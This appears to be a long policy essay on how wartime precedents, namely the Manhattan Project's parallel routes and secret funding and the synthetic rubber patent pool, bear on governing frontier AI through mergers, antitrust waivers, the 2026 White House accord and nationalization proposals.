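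Lenfle argues that this was possible because each enrichment plant took in uranium and produced more enriched uranium, so the plants could be linked without redesign, and because Groves and Oppenheimer had authority over the whole effort and could see all of it. Even then, changing course took planning. In July 1944 Oppenheimer wound down part of the plutonium gun program, but told Groves that for the next month the laboratory should be able to return to it without losing more than a month's work. He was allowing for the possibility that the new measurements were wrong.

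The Manhattan Project's records show that its original plan would have failed and that Groves and Oppenheimer had to change it substantially. But we can't infer from one famous success how often this kind of flexibility helps.

*Lost Roots* (Lenfle and Loch, 2010) argues that standard project management later lost this flexibility. Managers now usually define the goal and the system at the start, then work through fixed phases, deciding after each whether to continue. The paper traces this method to the 1960s, when Robert McNamara's Defense Department introduced tighter central control. NASA and the department wrote the method into their procedures, and the Project Management Institute taught it to a generation of managers. Experienced managers in Lenfle and Loch's seminars react with distaste when they hear what the Manhattan Project did.

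De Meyer, Loch and Pich (2006), in *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty*, describe the first plant to use a new process for turning iron ore into iron briquettes. The team prepared detailed lists of risks and responses, but few of the listed problems occurred after startup in 1999, and unexpected ones kept appearing for more than a year. The company replaced the project's leaders, although the plant eventually worked and competitors' versions did not. De Meyer and colleagues recommend either learning and replanning during the project, or running several attempts and selecting the best. They think a risk list can give managers false confidence in a field where nobody can name the main risks.

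A modern program could copy only part of Groves's style. Lenfle and Loch (2017), in *Has Megaproject management lost its way?*, accept that large projects then had fewer interested parties to satisfy, because the government treated them as national priorities. Groves could change a plant's purpose with a few conversations. A public AI program would have to deal with Congress, company shareholders, regulators and local residents.

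### When another route is worth paying for

The basic case for parallel routes is simple probability. Suppose there are four routes and each has a 0.3 chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 0.24, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.76. The general formula is:

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the chance that route i succeeds, and the symbol ∏ means multiplying together the chances of failure for all the routes.

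The chance that at least one route succeeds is much lower if the routes depend on the same uncertain assumption. Suppose the assumption has a 0.5 chance of being true, and each route succeeds with probability 0.6 if it is true and never if it is false. Each route still has a 0.3 chance overall (0.5 × 0.6), but the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or about 0.49. Adding more routes that depend on the assumption cannot raise it above 0.5. If the four routes always succeed or fail together, the chance is 0.30, the same as for one.

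The Manhattan Project's rival routes also rested on shared assumptions. In October 1942 Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they had estimated the material needed for each bomb. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 percent, but they said within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Rival enrichment plants offered little protection against an error that large, because every plant might have been too small. They protected the project much better against faults in a particular machine.

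More routes also cost more, so a manager needs a rule for when to stop adding them. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, studied this problem for the Air Force. Nelson (1959) argues in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that parallel work is most clearly worthwhile when the technical advance is large, the best route is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

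Nelson's 1961 paper on the subject, which Scherer reexamines, uses a fighter aircraft as its example. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 0.4 chance of revealing a good design. A good design then needs another $50 million and 20 months, compared with $100 million and 50 months for a poor one. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and develop the best. The averages below come from Nelson's figures. The last row adds Scherer's alternative of building up to three prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good design.

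| Plan | Expected cost, $ millions | Expected time, months | Cost plus $1 million for each month taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Five at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |
| Up to three, one at a time | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Two prototypes are both faster and cheaper than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from developing a poor design. After that, speed costs money. Another route is worth adding if its price is less than the later development cost it is expected to save plus the value of the time it is expected to save. If there are already n prototypes, one more helps only when all the others are poor and the new one is good, which has a probability of 0.6ⁿ × 0.4. It then saves $50 million and 30 months. If a month is worth v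 million dollars, the rule is to add the prototype when:

10 < 0.4 × 0.6ⁿ × (50 + 30v)

At $1 million a month, the third prototype passes this test and the fourth does not. The fourth becomes worthwhile at about $2.2 million a month, and the fifth at about $4.8 million. If saving a month is worth less than about $500,000, Scherer's one-at-a-time plan beats all the parallel ones. He criticizes Nelson for leaving out that plan and for treating delay as a fixed monthly charge. Scherer prefers to count the benefits the finished project would have provided during the delay, which can vary from month to month.

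In October 1942 Groves said that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money. The project was building full-scale plants rather than cheap prototypes, so it did not meet one of Nelson's conditions, and only the war could justify that.

With AGI, people disagree about v itself. A firm racing its competitors may value a month saved at billions of dollars. Someone who thinks society needs longer to prepare would value it at zero or less, and the rule would then favor trying routes one at a time. The argument for parallel work therefore depends on the view that it is better for AGI to arrive sooner.

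### How alike the AI firms' methods are

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are already pursuing advanced AI in parallel without a government sponsor. That is at least as many separate efforts as the bomb project had in 1942. But the companies' methods are much more alike than the bomb project's magnets, centrifuges and reactors were.

The main shared method is the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It processes text by calculating how strongly each part bears on the others. Developers train a large transformer on huge amounts of data, then train it further on particular tasks. Chessen and Martell wrote in April 2025 that private investment in transformers was substantial and heavily concentrated on generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. They did not estimate spending on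 other designs, which is hard to estimate reliably from outside because AI companies rarely break down their published research budgets by type of design.

Firms have good reasons to make similar choices. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* observes that when a technical problem is widely known, many of the possible ways of attacking it are too. A firm that sees a rival succeed with one method can often adopt it. Firms may also converge because they have the resources for only a few attempts. Innovation Growth Lab's *building collective capacity for experimentation* describes research on innovation in general, which found that firms that each run only one experiment tend to choose the same promising idea. If the idea is wrong, they all fail. The research did not study AI, but it may apply to frontier AI, where one very large training run can use much of a company's computing power.

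The example with a shared assumption therefore describes the AI firms better than the one with independent routes. If transformers can reach AGI with more computing and better training, several firms will probably get there at about the same time, but if they can't, having many firms use them helps little. The firms also rely on many of the same chips, so a war over Taiwan could hold back most of the firms at once.

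AI firms using the same basic network can still differ in their data, training methods and research priorities, and some of these differences could be decisive. The gun and implosion bombs also had different designs, though both used explosives, metal and fissile material. Outsiders can't easily tell which differences between firms will matter, just as the scientists at Los Alamos didn't know in early 1944 which differences between the bombs would.

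### Merging the firms or paying for neglected routes

Some proposals for a national AGI project would combine the leading firms' computing power and staff. One objection is that this would remove useful duplication. Acquisition Talk similarly argues that overlapping defense programs, including those in AI, are useful while nobody knows what works, because separate teams can find out and also learn from each other.

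Economic theory only partly supports this. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a probability model to show that some duplication is worthwhile under uncertainty, but that competing firms may do too much of it. In the example with four similar routes, whose numbers are only illustrative, cutting the routes to two lowers the chance of at least one success from 0.49 to 0.42, and cutting them to one lowers it to 0.30. A single merged effort would have more computing power, and so a better chance than each firm had separately. But to match the original four, it would have to succeed about 97 percent of the time when the shared assumption was true, which is a demanding standard.

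AI firms could merge without merging their methods. The Manhattan Project ran several routes under one authority, which allowed Groves to connect rival plants. Separate AI firms can't easily do the same. The weights of differently designed models can't be combined the way partly enriched uranium could. One model's output can help train another, but the leading firms' terms of use generally forbid competitors to do this. A merged project could remove these legal barriers. It might also narrow the search, because, as Scherer warns, a single organization running many trials may favor certain broad approaches. The Manhattan Project's leaders nearly narrowed their own search when they considered relying entirely on Lawrence's method.

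The risk of accidents is a stronger argument for merging projects, though it is easy to miss in the bomb's history. When a uranium process failed, the project lost time and money, but a failed AGI project could hurt people outside it. Adding independent projects raises the chance of at least one accident, just as it raises the chance of at least one success. If each of four independent projects had a 5 percent chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident would be about 19 percent. People who worry most about accidents therefore have a reason to want fewer projects, even if that lowers the chance of success.

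Chessen and Martell instead propose public funding for technical approaches outside the current commercial focus, partly because China might otherwise succeed with a method that the United States had neglected. The probability example strongly supports their proposal, provided the new route is independent of the existing ones. A fifth firm using the same approach, with the same 0.3 chance as the others, would raise the overall chance of success by less than one percentage point. An independent route with only a 0.1 chance would raise it by about five points.

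Nelson's condition about cheap prototypes also helps their case. A government could fund many small experiments with unusual designs and drop most of them early, for a tiny fraction of what K-25 cost. But a design that does well in a small test may lose its advantage at a larger scale, and one that does poorly may work well only when it is larger. The program would eventually have to choose a few designs for expensive trials, as Conant's committee did.

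That choice would be harder than it was at Oak Ridge. Groves could compare plants by how much uranium-235 they produced and how pure it was. AGI has no equivalent measure, and designs that are already useful will tend to do better on current tests and in sales. Chessen and Martell do not say which alternatives they would fund, how much they would spend, or how officials would decide when to stop. Their idea still suits present conditions better than a merger, because it would add the kind of variety that the firms seem to lack and would keep them competing.

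## Synthetic rubber: the state as coordinator of rival firms

The wartime rubber program started with oil, chemical and tire companies that already understood the technology but distrusted one another, whereas the Manhattan Project had to create an industry. The government persuaded the rubber program's companies to share patents, paid for their plants and bought what they made. AI also starts with capable private rivals, so the rubber program is in some ways a closer precedent than the Manhattan Project, though far fewer people cite it.

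### The loss of natural rubber

Before the war, the United States got almost all its rubber from plantations in Southeast Asia. Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled most of the region. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025) puts the loss at 97 percent of the country's supply. About 70 percent of rubber went into tires, which army trucks and military aircraft needed.

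The government's rubber stockpile was small. Even at its peak in April 1942, it held 634,152 long tons (a long ton is 2,240 pounds), less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use. Field blames much of this on Jesse Jones, who ran the government's main lending agency. Through it, he also ran the Rubber Reserve Company, founded in June 1940 to buy rubber for the government. The company would not pay more than 18.5 cents a pound, because Jones hoped prices would fall and feared being accused of waste. He also held up proposals for synthetic rubber plants. When a warehouse fire destroyed at least 15,000 long tons in October 1941, he reportedly said it was a good thing they had insurance.

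### One recipe and a pool of patents

Chemists make synthetic rubber by linking small molecules into long chains. The best candidate for tires was Buna S, made from roughly three parts butadiene and one part styrene. The German company I.G. Farben had developed it, and Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights through a series of deals. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo 1959), a critical study for a Senate subcommittee, describes these deals in detail.

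On December 19, 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, Standard and the four largest tire companies agreed to exchange technical information on Buna S. The Rubber Reserve Company then let other companies join. Each company that joined licensed its patents on this type of rubber to Rubber Reserve and could use everyone else's for free. Officials named the common product GR-S, for "government rubber" made with styrene. According to NIST, the federal standards institute, every plant had to meet the same specifications. NIST helped standardize the tests starting in 1943.

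The terms for the two ingredients, butadiene and styrene, were looser. Companies kept their patents on making them, and Rubber Reserve paid a flat royalty of an eighth of a cent a pound. The companies divided this money according to whose processes each used. A technical adviser decided which information to pass from one company to another.

The government owned the plants and hired companies to run them for their costs plus a fixed fee, much as the Army did at Oak Ridge. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) counts about 51 plants. NIST counts 15, probably because it includes only those that made finished rubber.

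### Alcohol or petroleum

Butadiene was the hardest ingredient to obtain. Companies could make it from petroleum or from grain alcohol. The first plans relied on petroleum, partly because officials believed the country had no alcohol to spare. Jones later told investigators, "I didn't know you could make it out of alcohol." A Senate committee under Guy Gillette of Iowa, a farm state, argued for using grain, and by May 1942 officials had found enough alcohol for about 200,000 tons of rubber.

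Another drawback of petroleum was that the refinery gases used to make butadiene were also needed for high-octane aviation fuel. Critics warned in 1942 that the two programs would compete for the gases. In a July memorandum, Thurman Arnold, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, made the more serious charge that officials with ties to Standard's patent group were rejecting outsiders' processes. He predicted that a butadiene shortage would hold back output in 1943.

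President Roosevelt appointed a committee in August to settle the matter. The financier Bernard Baruch chaired it, and the other members were Karl Compton, the president of MIT, and James Conant, who had recommended pursuing every route to the bomb that May. In September the committee reported that the government had relied on one part-time technical adviser and on industry committees for a program costing more than $600 million. It called for a single rubber administrator with his own technical staff.

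But the committee kept the existing mixture of alcohol and petroleum plants rather than choosing between the processes. It asked for more capacity and told the new administrator to "bull the present program through." Roosevelt appointed William Jeffers, a railroad president, as Rubber Director. Because the committee had frozen the technical plan and left construction to Rubber Reserve, Jeffers spent most of his effort getting the rubber program equipment and materials ahead of other war programs.

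Keeping both routes turned out well. Alcohol plants supplied 82 percent of the butadiene in 1943, and some eventually ran at twice their rated capacity, while petroleum plants struggled with delays and competition from aviation fuel. Solo calculates that adding 163,000 tons of capacity to the alcohol plants already under contract would have been enough to match the country's wartime peak, without the 415,500 tons of petroleum capacity it built. He concludes that, for the war effort, nearly all the spending on petroleum plants was wasted. But he wrote this knowing which process had worked. It was sensible to pay for both in 1942, although the warning about aviation fuel gave officials a reason to rely less on petroleum than they did.

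### How fast output grew

The polymer-science site pslc.ws gives the yearly output of GR-S. The shares of butadiene come from Solo's figures.

| Year | GR-S output, long tons | Butadiene made from alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | – |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 82% |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 65% |
| 1945 | 756,042 | – |

ICIS gives the first figure as 3,271, so one of the two sources probably transposed the digits. With either figure, output rose about two-hundredfold in three years. By 1945 the plants were making almost as much rubber as the country had used in 1941.

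Even so, the program missed its most important target. The Baruch committee wanted 596,000 tons of synthetic rubber of all kinds in 1943, when it expected the Allies to invade Europe, and the plants made 217,235. Solo thinks the Allies escaped serious consequences only because they put off the invasion until 1944. By then there was a surplus of synthetic rubber, but not enough of the natural rubber that still had to be blended with it for large truck and aircraft tires. Field thinks the country would have run out of natural rubber if the war had continued into 1946.

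The committee put investment at $600 million, about a third of what the Manhattan Project had spent by the end of 1945. NIST's claim that the country spent as much on rubber as on the atomic bomb could be true only if the total also includes large sums for running the plants and buying natural rubber.

### Whether sharing discouraged invention

The patent pool helped companies start quickly, but Solo argues that it left them with little reason to improve their processes. Suppose company A could adopt a cheaper butadiene process that company B had patented. The government covered A's costs, so A would gain nothing from the saving. B could also claim part of A's royalty, so A would do better to keep its old process.

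The royalty was probably too small to matter much. At an eighth of a cent a pound, the payment on all the butadiene made in 1944 would have been about $1.4 million, split among some of the largest companies in the country. The lack of any reward for cutting costs is a stronger part of Solo's argument. Research contracts had the same fault, because Rubber Reserve paid for effort and offered nothing extra for results. By 1952 it had spent $40.9 million on research, including $24.4 million to companies and $12.9 million to universities.

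The exchange of information also worked badly for newcomers. A company could ask for data only if it already knew that a rival had them, and it had to justify each request. All requests went through one part-time adviser, who also settled patent disputes and helped run a research institute in Pittsburgh.

In *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, Morris (2017) follows the joint research from 1942 to 1956 and concludes that it ultimately failed. He thinks vigorous competition does more for innovation.

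Defenders of the program emphasize what the companies achieved together. ICIS quotes one of them, Inman, who doubts that even our grandchildren will see collaboration like it. They have a good case for the war years, when switching to a better recipe could have interrupted production. Chemists already knew how to make "cold rubber," a superior version, but tire manufacturers did not want to adjust their equipment for it during the war. Solo also admits that companies hoping to buy the plants they ran had some reason to improve them.

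These replies are weaker for the decade after 1945, when the emergency was over but research funding continued on similar terms. But it is hard to know what competing companies would have invented in those years, because the government owned nearly all of the industry.

The sharing ended before government ownership did. Companies pressed to leave the agreements, and the pool for GR-S closed in 1946, the one for styrene in 1948, and the one for butadiene in 1952. Congress passed a law in 1953 for selling the remaining plants, and most went to private buyers in 1955. At Institute, West Virginia, Union Carbide had already bought the butadiene and styrene works in 1947 (Woomer 2024, *Synthetic Rubber*), and B. F. Goodrich took over the rubber plant.

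Operators had an advantage in these sales. Solo points out that a company could fill a government plant with equipment that depended on its own patents, which made the plant less attractive to other buyers. Rubber Reserve had done little to prevent this when it wrote the agreements in 1942.

### What made it work, and what AI lacks

The companies were making a known product. German factories were already producing Buna S, and anyone could test whether a batch met the specification. The government was the main customer and owned the plants, so companies did not have to compete for sales or risk their own capital. In peacetime, a pact among competitors over patents and production would have exposed them to an antitrust case, but the government was a party to the wartime agreements, which greatly reduced that risk.

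AI developers have no common recipe to share, and each hopes its next model will differ from its rivals'. They own or rent their data centers and sell to millions of customers. Their knowledge is also harder to pool. A patent is a public document, so an owner who licenses it gives up only some royalties or market share. Much of what an AI firm knows about training is secret, and the firm can't take it back once a rival has seen it.

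A pool like the one for synthetic rubber would suit safety work better than model development. Firms could agree on standard tests for dangerous capabilities, as the rubber plants used standard tests for GR-S, and share records of accidents and attacks. A body that collected these records would need enough staff to search them and warn firms about problems they did not know to ask about.

If sharing reduces the reward for invention, as Solo argued in criticizing the patent pool, a government racing China on AI would see that as a serious defect, but people who think AI is advancing too fast might see it as an advantage.

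### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is now the main American law for directing industry in an emergency. It lets the president put government orders ahead of others and support production with loans and purchase commitments. Congress has since extended it to natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties now use the law as a general tool of economic intervention.

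Presidents have already used the Defense Production Act on AI, or considered using it. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the Biden administration was using it to make developers share safety test results. President Trump revoked the underlying order when he returned to office in January 2025. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes a Pentagon ultimatum to the AI company Anthropic in which the Act came up again.

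The Act is less useful when an industry is already at full capacity. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* describes a plan to spend $150 million on fuel production in the autumn of 2026. Analysts expected little effect, because refineries had no spare capacity and adding more takes months. An order for more AI chips would face a similar limit.

Section 708 of the Act comes closer to the rubber agreements. It protects competitors from antitrust liability when they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the president initiates. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, the attorney general must consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then find that the agreement is necessary for national defense and that no less restrictive arrangement would do. The government must normally publish the agreement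 and hold the meetings in public, and the attorney general reports on it to Congress every year.

Trump has authorized this protection twice in his second term, for munitions and for nuclear energy. Both agreements aim to increase supply. In principle, the government could use Section 708 for AI safety too, perhaps for sharing information about attacks on AI firms. An agreement to slow development would be harder to fit under it. The president would have to start the process, and Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown.

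### Antitrust law and a slower pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI firms to slow development of their most capable models so that safety research could catch up. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators working inside the firms, coordination across the industry, and international cooperation. He thought the second step would require the government to issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations.

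Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains why firms might want protection from antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree to limit output, and a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. A separate law on cooperative research limits damages for qualifying ventures and requires courts to weigh their benefits against their harm to competition, but it does not make them immune.

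The request soon reached Congress. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to put an exemption into law. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes firms asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than permission to talk about safety.

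FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express). He worried that new rules would keep out competitors while the exemption let the leading firms cooperate. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar objection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

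Some opponents of an exemption think existing law already allows the useful kinds of cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver, and said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

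These assurances are convincing for technical information. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share details of cyberattacks and defenses, such as the signatures of malicious software. The same reasoning would cover sharing a method for tricking a model into giving dangerous instructions. But the statement did not cover plans for output, and it does not settle whether AI firms may agree on when to train or release a model. Amodei's proposal would need a clear answer to that question.

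Even guidance from regulators might not be enough, because customers can bring antitrust cases themselves. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported one such case on September 21. The suit alleges that the four firms coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The allegation is not proof of an agreement, but the prospect of such suits could discourage the firms from making one.

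The rubber program partly supports Ferguson's suspicion. Arnold had warned of a small group of companies shaping a national program around their own interests, and Solo's evidence on patents and plant sales suggests this was a real danger. But the program also shows that cooperation can work when the government takes part and pays for independent advice, which it was slow to do in 1942. A simple waiver would let AI firms cooperate without any of that supervision, while an agreement under Section 708 would provide more of it.

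### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, through which Elon Musk now runs his AI business. The vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

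Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe four layers of checks:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, looking for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for attempts to enter computer systems without permission.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
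- An outside auditor examines the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure that managers act on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding." An October essay in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, dismisses it as self-regulation and calls for compulsory licensing and independent tests before release.

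On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Ferguson became one of its vice chairs while his agency was investigating several leading AI companies. At a meeting on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They would also "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then.

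The dates make it easier for outsiders to notice a company that does nothing, but a company that hires a lenient auditor is still hard to judge, since each signatory chooses its own. The wartime government had much more power over the rubber companies because it owned the plants, bought the output, and could refuse a batch that failed the common test.

### Calls to nationalize the AI firms

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich men should not control it. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, expects pressure for nationalization to come from lawsuits. He says in NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* that AI firms facing unlimited liability may have to ask the government to take them over. Karp was partly accusing those firms of wanting a rescue, and he warned that a takeover could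 destroy their value and perhaps bring down the stock market.

Ownership is only one form of state involvement, but the debate often conflates several. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) criticizes Italy's Five Star Movement for this. The party has called for "state-run" AI to protect public institutions from large technology companies, but the article argues that a country can keep its data under its own laws, and check that systems are secure, without owning the companies. It also notes that neither Amodei nor Sam Altman of OpenAI has asked for nationalization, although both want a larger role for government.

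In June 2026 Trump suggested a milder step, saying the government might take shares in leading AI companies (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had discussed a 5 percent stake. The model is the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which came without a board seat. Such a stake could bring taxpayers some of the profits, but it would give officials little say over what a company trains or releases.

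Buying OpenAI and Anthropic outright would cost about 11 percent of a year's GDP at the valuations they were reportedly seeking in the autumn of 2026, which were $1.4 trillion for OpenAI and nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. If the threat of a takeover had already caused the companies' valuations to collapse, the two sides would probably spend years in court over the price. The rubber program avoided this problem because the government paid to build most of the plants instead of buying existing ones.

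Adam Thierer makes a broader objection to state control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs, and he urges the United States to reject them. This pattern is a reason for caution, but earlier calls may have been wrong for reasons that do not apply to AI, and almost everyone accepts state control of nuclear weapons.

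According to Solo's history, the government owned the rubber plants but did not understand the technology well enough to direct the companies running them, so it mostly bargained over terms. He thought that executives who no longer faced competition or losses became a kind of public official, but a less accountable one. A government that bought an AI company and kept its managers could end up with the same arrangement. To avoid this, it would need its own experts who could question a training plan and recognize an unsafe model, and it could start hiring them without buying a company.

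## Secret money and congressional oversight of the Manhattan Project

Congress normally supervises federal programs by controlling their funding. It provided nearly $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, but only seven or eight of its 531 members knew they were paying for an atomic bomb.

### How the War Department hid the money

Vannevar Bush asked for unusual funding arrangements as soon as the project needed large sums. In a letter to President Roosevelt at the end of 1942, excerpted in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011), he estimated that building a bomb would cost $400 million, of which $315 million still had to be found. He suggested that Roosevelt ask Congress for the remainder in the spring as money to spend at his own discretion, because defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy." Roosevelt approved the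 full-scale program on December 28. *The Manhattan Project* states that Bush's December 16 report itemized $500 million, so the two figures may come from different versions of the estimate.

After that, the Army took the money from broad headings in its own budget. On February 25, 1945, Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, explained to his superior, Henry Stimson, that some of it came from funds for the Corps of Engineers and some from "Expediting Production," a heading Patterson supervised himself (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*).

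By 1944 the project had outgrown the original estimate. When spending peaked that August, it was fast enough to use up $400 million in less than four months. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for the *New York Times*, says officials also feared Germany was moving faster. They decided to ask congressional leaders for money specifically for the bomb, and Congress approved $800 million under "expediting production." Edmondson read the floor debates in both houses and found no real argument about the bill's contents.

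The $800 million was less than half of the total. Patterson told a House subcommittee in February 1945 that the project had spent $1.2 billion, so at least $400 million must have come from other appropriations. Brookings, which takes its costs from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, notes that each plant's actual annual cost is apparently unknown. Brookings's wartime total leaves out what the Air Forces spent modifying 46 bombers to carry the weapon.

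Historians disagree about when Manhattan Project funding became a "black budget," meaning secret spending under a misleading or empty label. Edmondson cites the journalist Tim Weiner, who traces the practice to the 1944 appropriation. Wellerstein dates it from Bush's 1942 request. The earlier date seems better, since Bush was already proposing to hide the purpose of the money from the committees that would provide it.

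### What the leaders learned in 1944

Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, together briefed Speaker Sam Rayburn and other House leaders. Patterson's memorandum dates the talk with the Speaker to "a year or so ago," which means around February 1944. Marshall's presence greatly impressed the House leaders. Rayburn later said he had never heard of Bush before the meeting.

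Marshall could not attend a separate meeting with senators, which upset Stimson. One senator got a telephone invitation an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Another, Elmer Thomas of Oklahoma, wrote in his memoirs that he had never heard the word "fission" until then. These men could judge whether they trusted Stimson and Marshall, but they had little way to judge whether the bomb would work or what it should cost.

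The officials also asked the leaders to discourage questions from other members. After the war, Groves said the leaders had told colleagues that the money was for the war effort and should not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Rayburn once saw a congressman who knew the secret talking to a reporter and looking guilty. He took the reporter aside and said, "If you're a good American, you're not going to write about this," and the reporter never did. Edmondson thinks Rayburn's account is simplified, and points out that wartime censorship would have made the secret hard for the reporter to publish anyway.

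More than seven or eight members of Congress knew part of the secret. Patterson and Marshall had discussed the project "in a general way" in closed sessions with the House subcommittee on military appropriations. Members also heard rumors of waste and expensive housing from constituents, since the project employed so many people and had trouble recruiting. So the War Department mostly hid the project's purpose but was much less successful at hiding its existence.

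### Truman and Engel

Senator Harry Truman of Missouri chaired a special committee on waste in the defense program. The committee could compel witnesses to appear, as the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview* records. In June 1943 it began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building Hanford. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry Truman* (OSTI), Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site out of his investigations. Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for what happened there.

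The committee kept some interest in the project and at some point decided to visit Pasco, but the War Department refused. Truman had the legal power to press the matter, but he accepted Stimson's word. He got a full explanation only when he became president in April 1945.

Albert Engel, a Republican representative from Michigan who sat on the military appropriations subcommittee, was more persistent. He paid for his own trips to military sites to look for waste, and became suspicious when the Army would not let him into Oak Ridge. Early in 1944 he insisted on inspecting the project immediately, but Patterson talked him out of it.

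A year later the War Department ran short of "Expediting Production" money and needed permission to transfer other funds into it. Patterson answered some of a subcommittee's questions in a closed session and declined to answer others. The subcommittee raised no objection, but Engel wrote Stimson an angry letter. Patterson thought Engel had been indiscreet even to dictate the letter to a stenographer.

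On February 24, 1945, Patterson and Groves went to see Engel and two other Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson assured them that Bush backed the project and that some of the country's most capable companies were running it. He also told them that he did not know what the project was, even though he was in charge of one of its two main sources of money.

Engel replied that he had a duty to find out how the War Department was spending public money and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. He had some leverage because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report the following Wednesday. Taber and Wigglesworth suggested showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and industrial plant.

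Patterson recommended giving Engel these figures, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being." He also suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives to visit the two main sites. Roosevelt approved a visit to Oak Ridge by Engel and a few colleagues. Edmondson believes that Roosevelt died before the visit took place and that Truman had to approve it again.

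The members finally visited Oak Ridge in 1945. According to Groves, they were so impressed that they asked whether it needed more money. Edmondson found no record of Engel's own opinion, and she warns against taking everything Groves wrote at face value. The government had already built the plants by then, so the visit came too late to have much influence on the cost.

### Whether the secrecy was justified

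The main argument for secrecy was that Germany might learn of the project. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, officials feared that Germany might speed up its own work or send spies and saboteurs, and that the Allies would lose the advantage of surprise. Telling Congress would have increased these risks. Wellerstein mentions a biographer's finding that Truman revealed something about the project's aim to a constituent.

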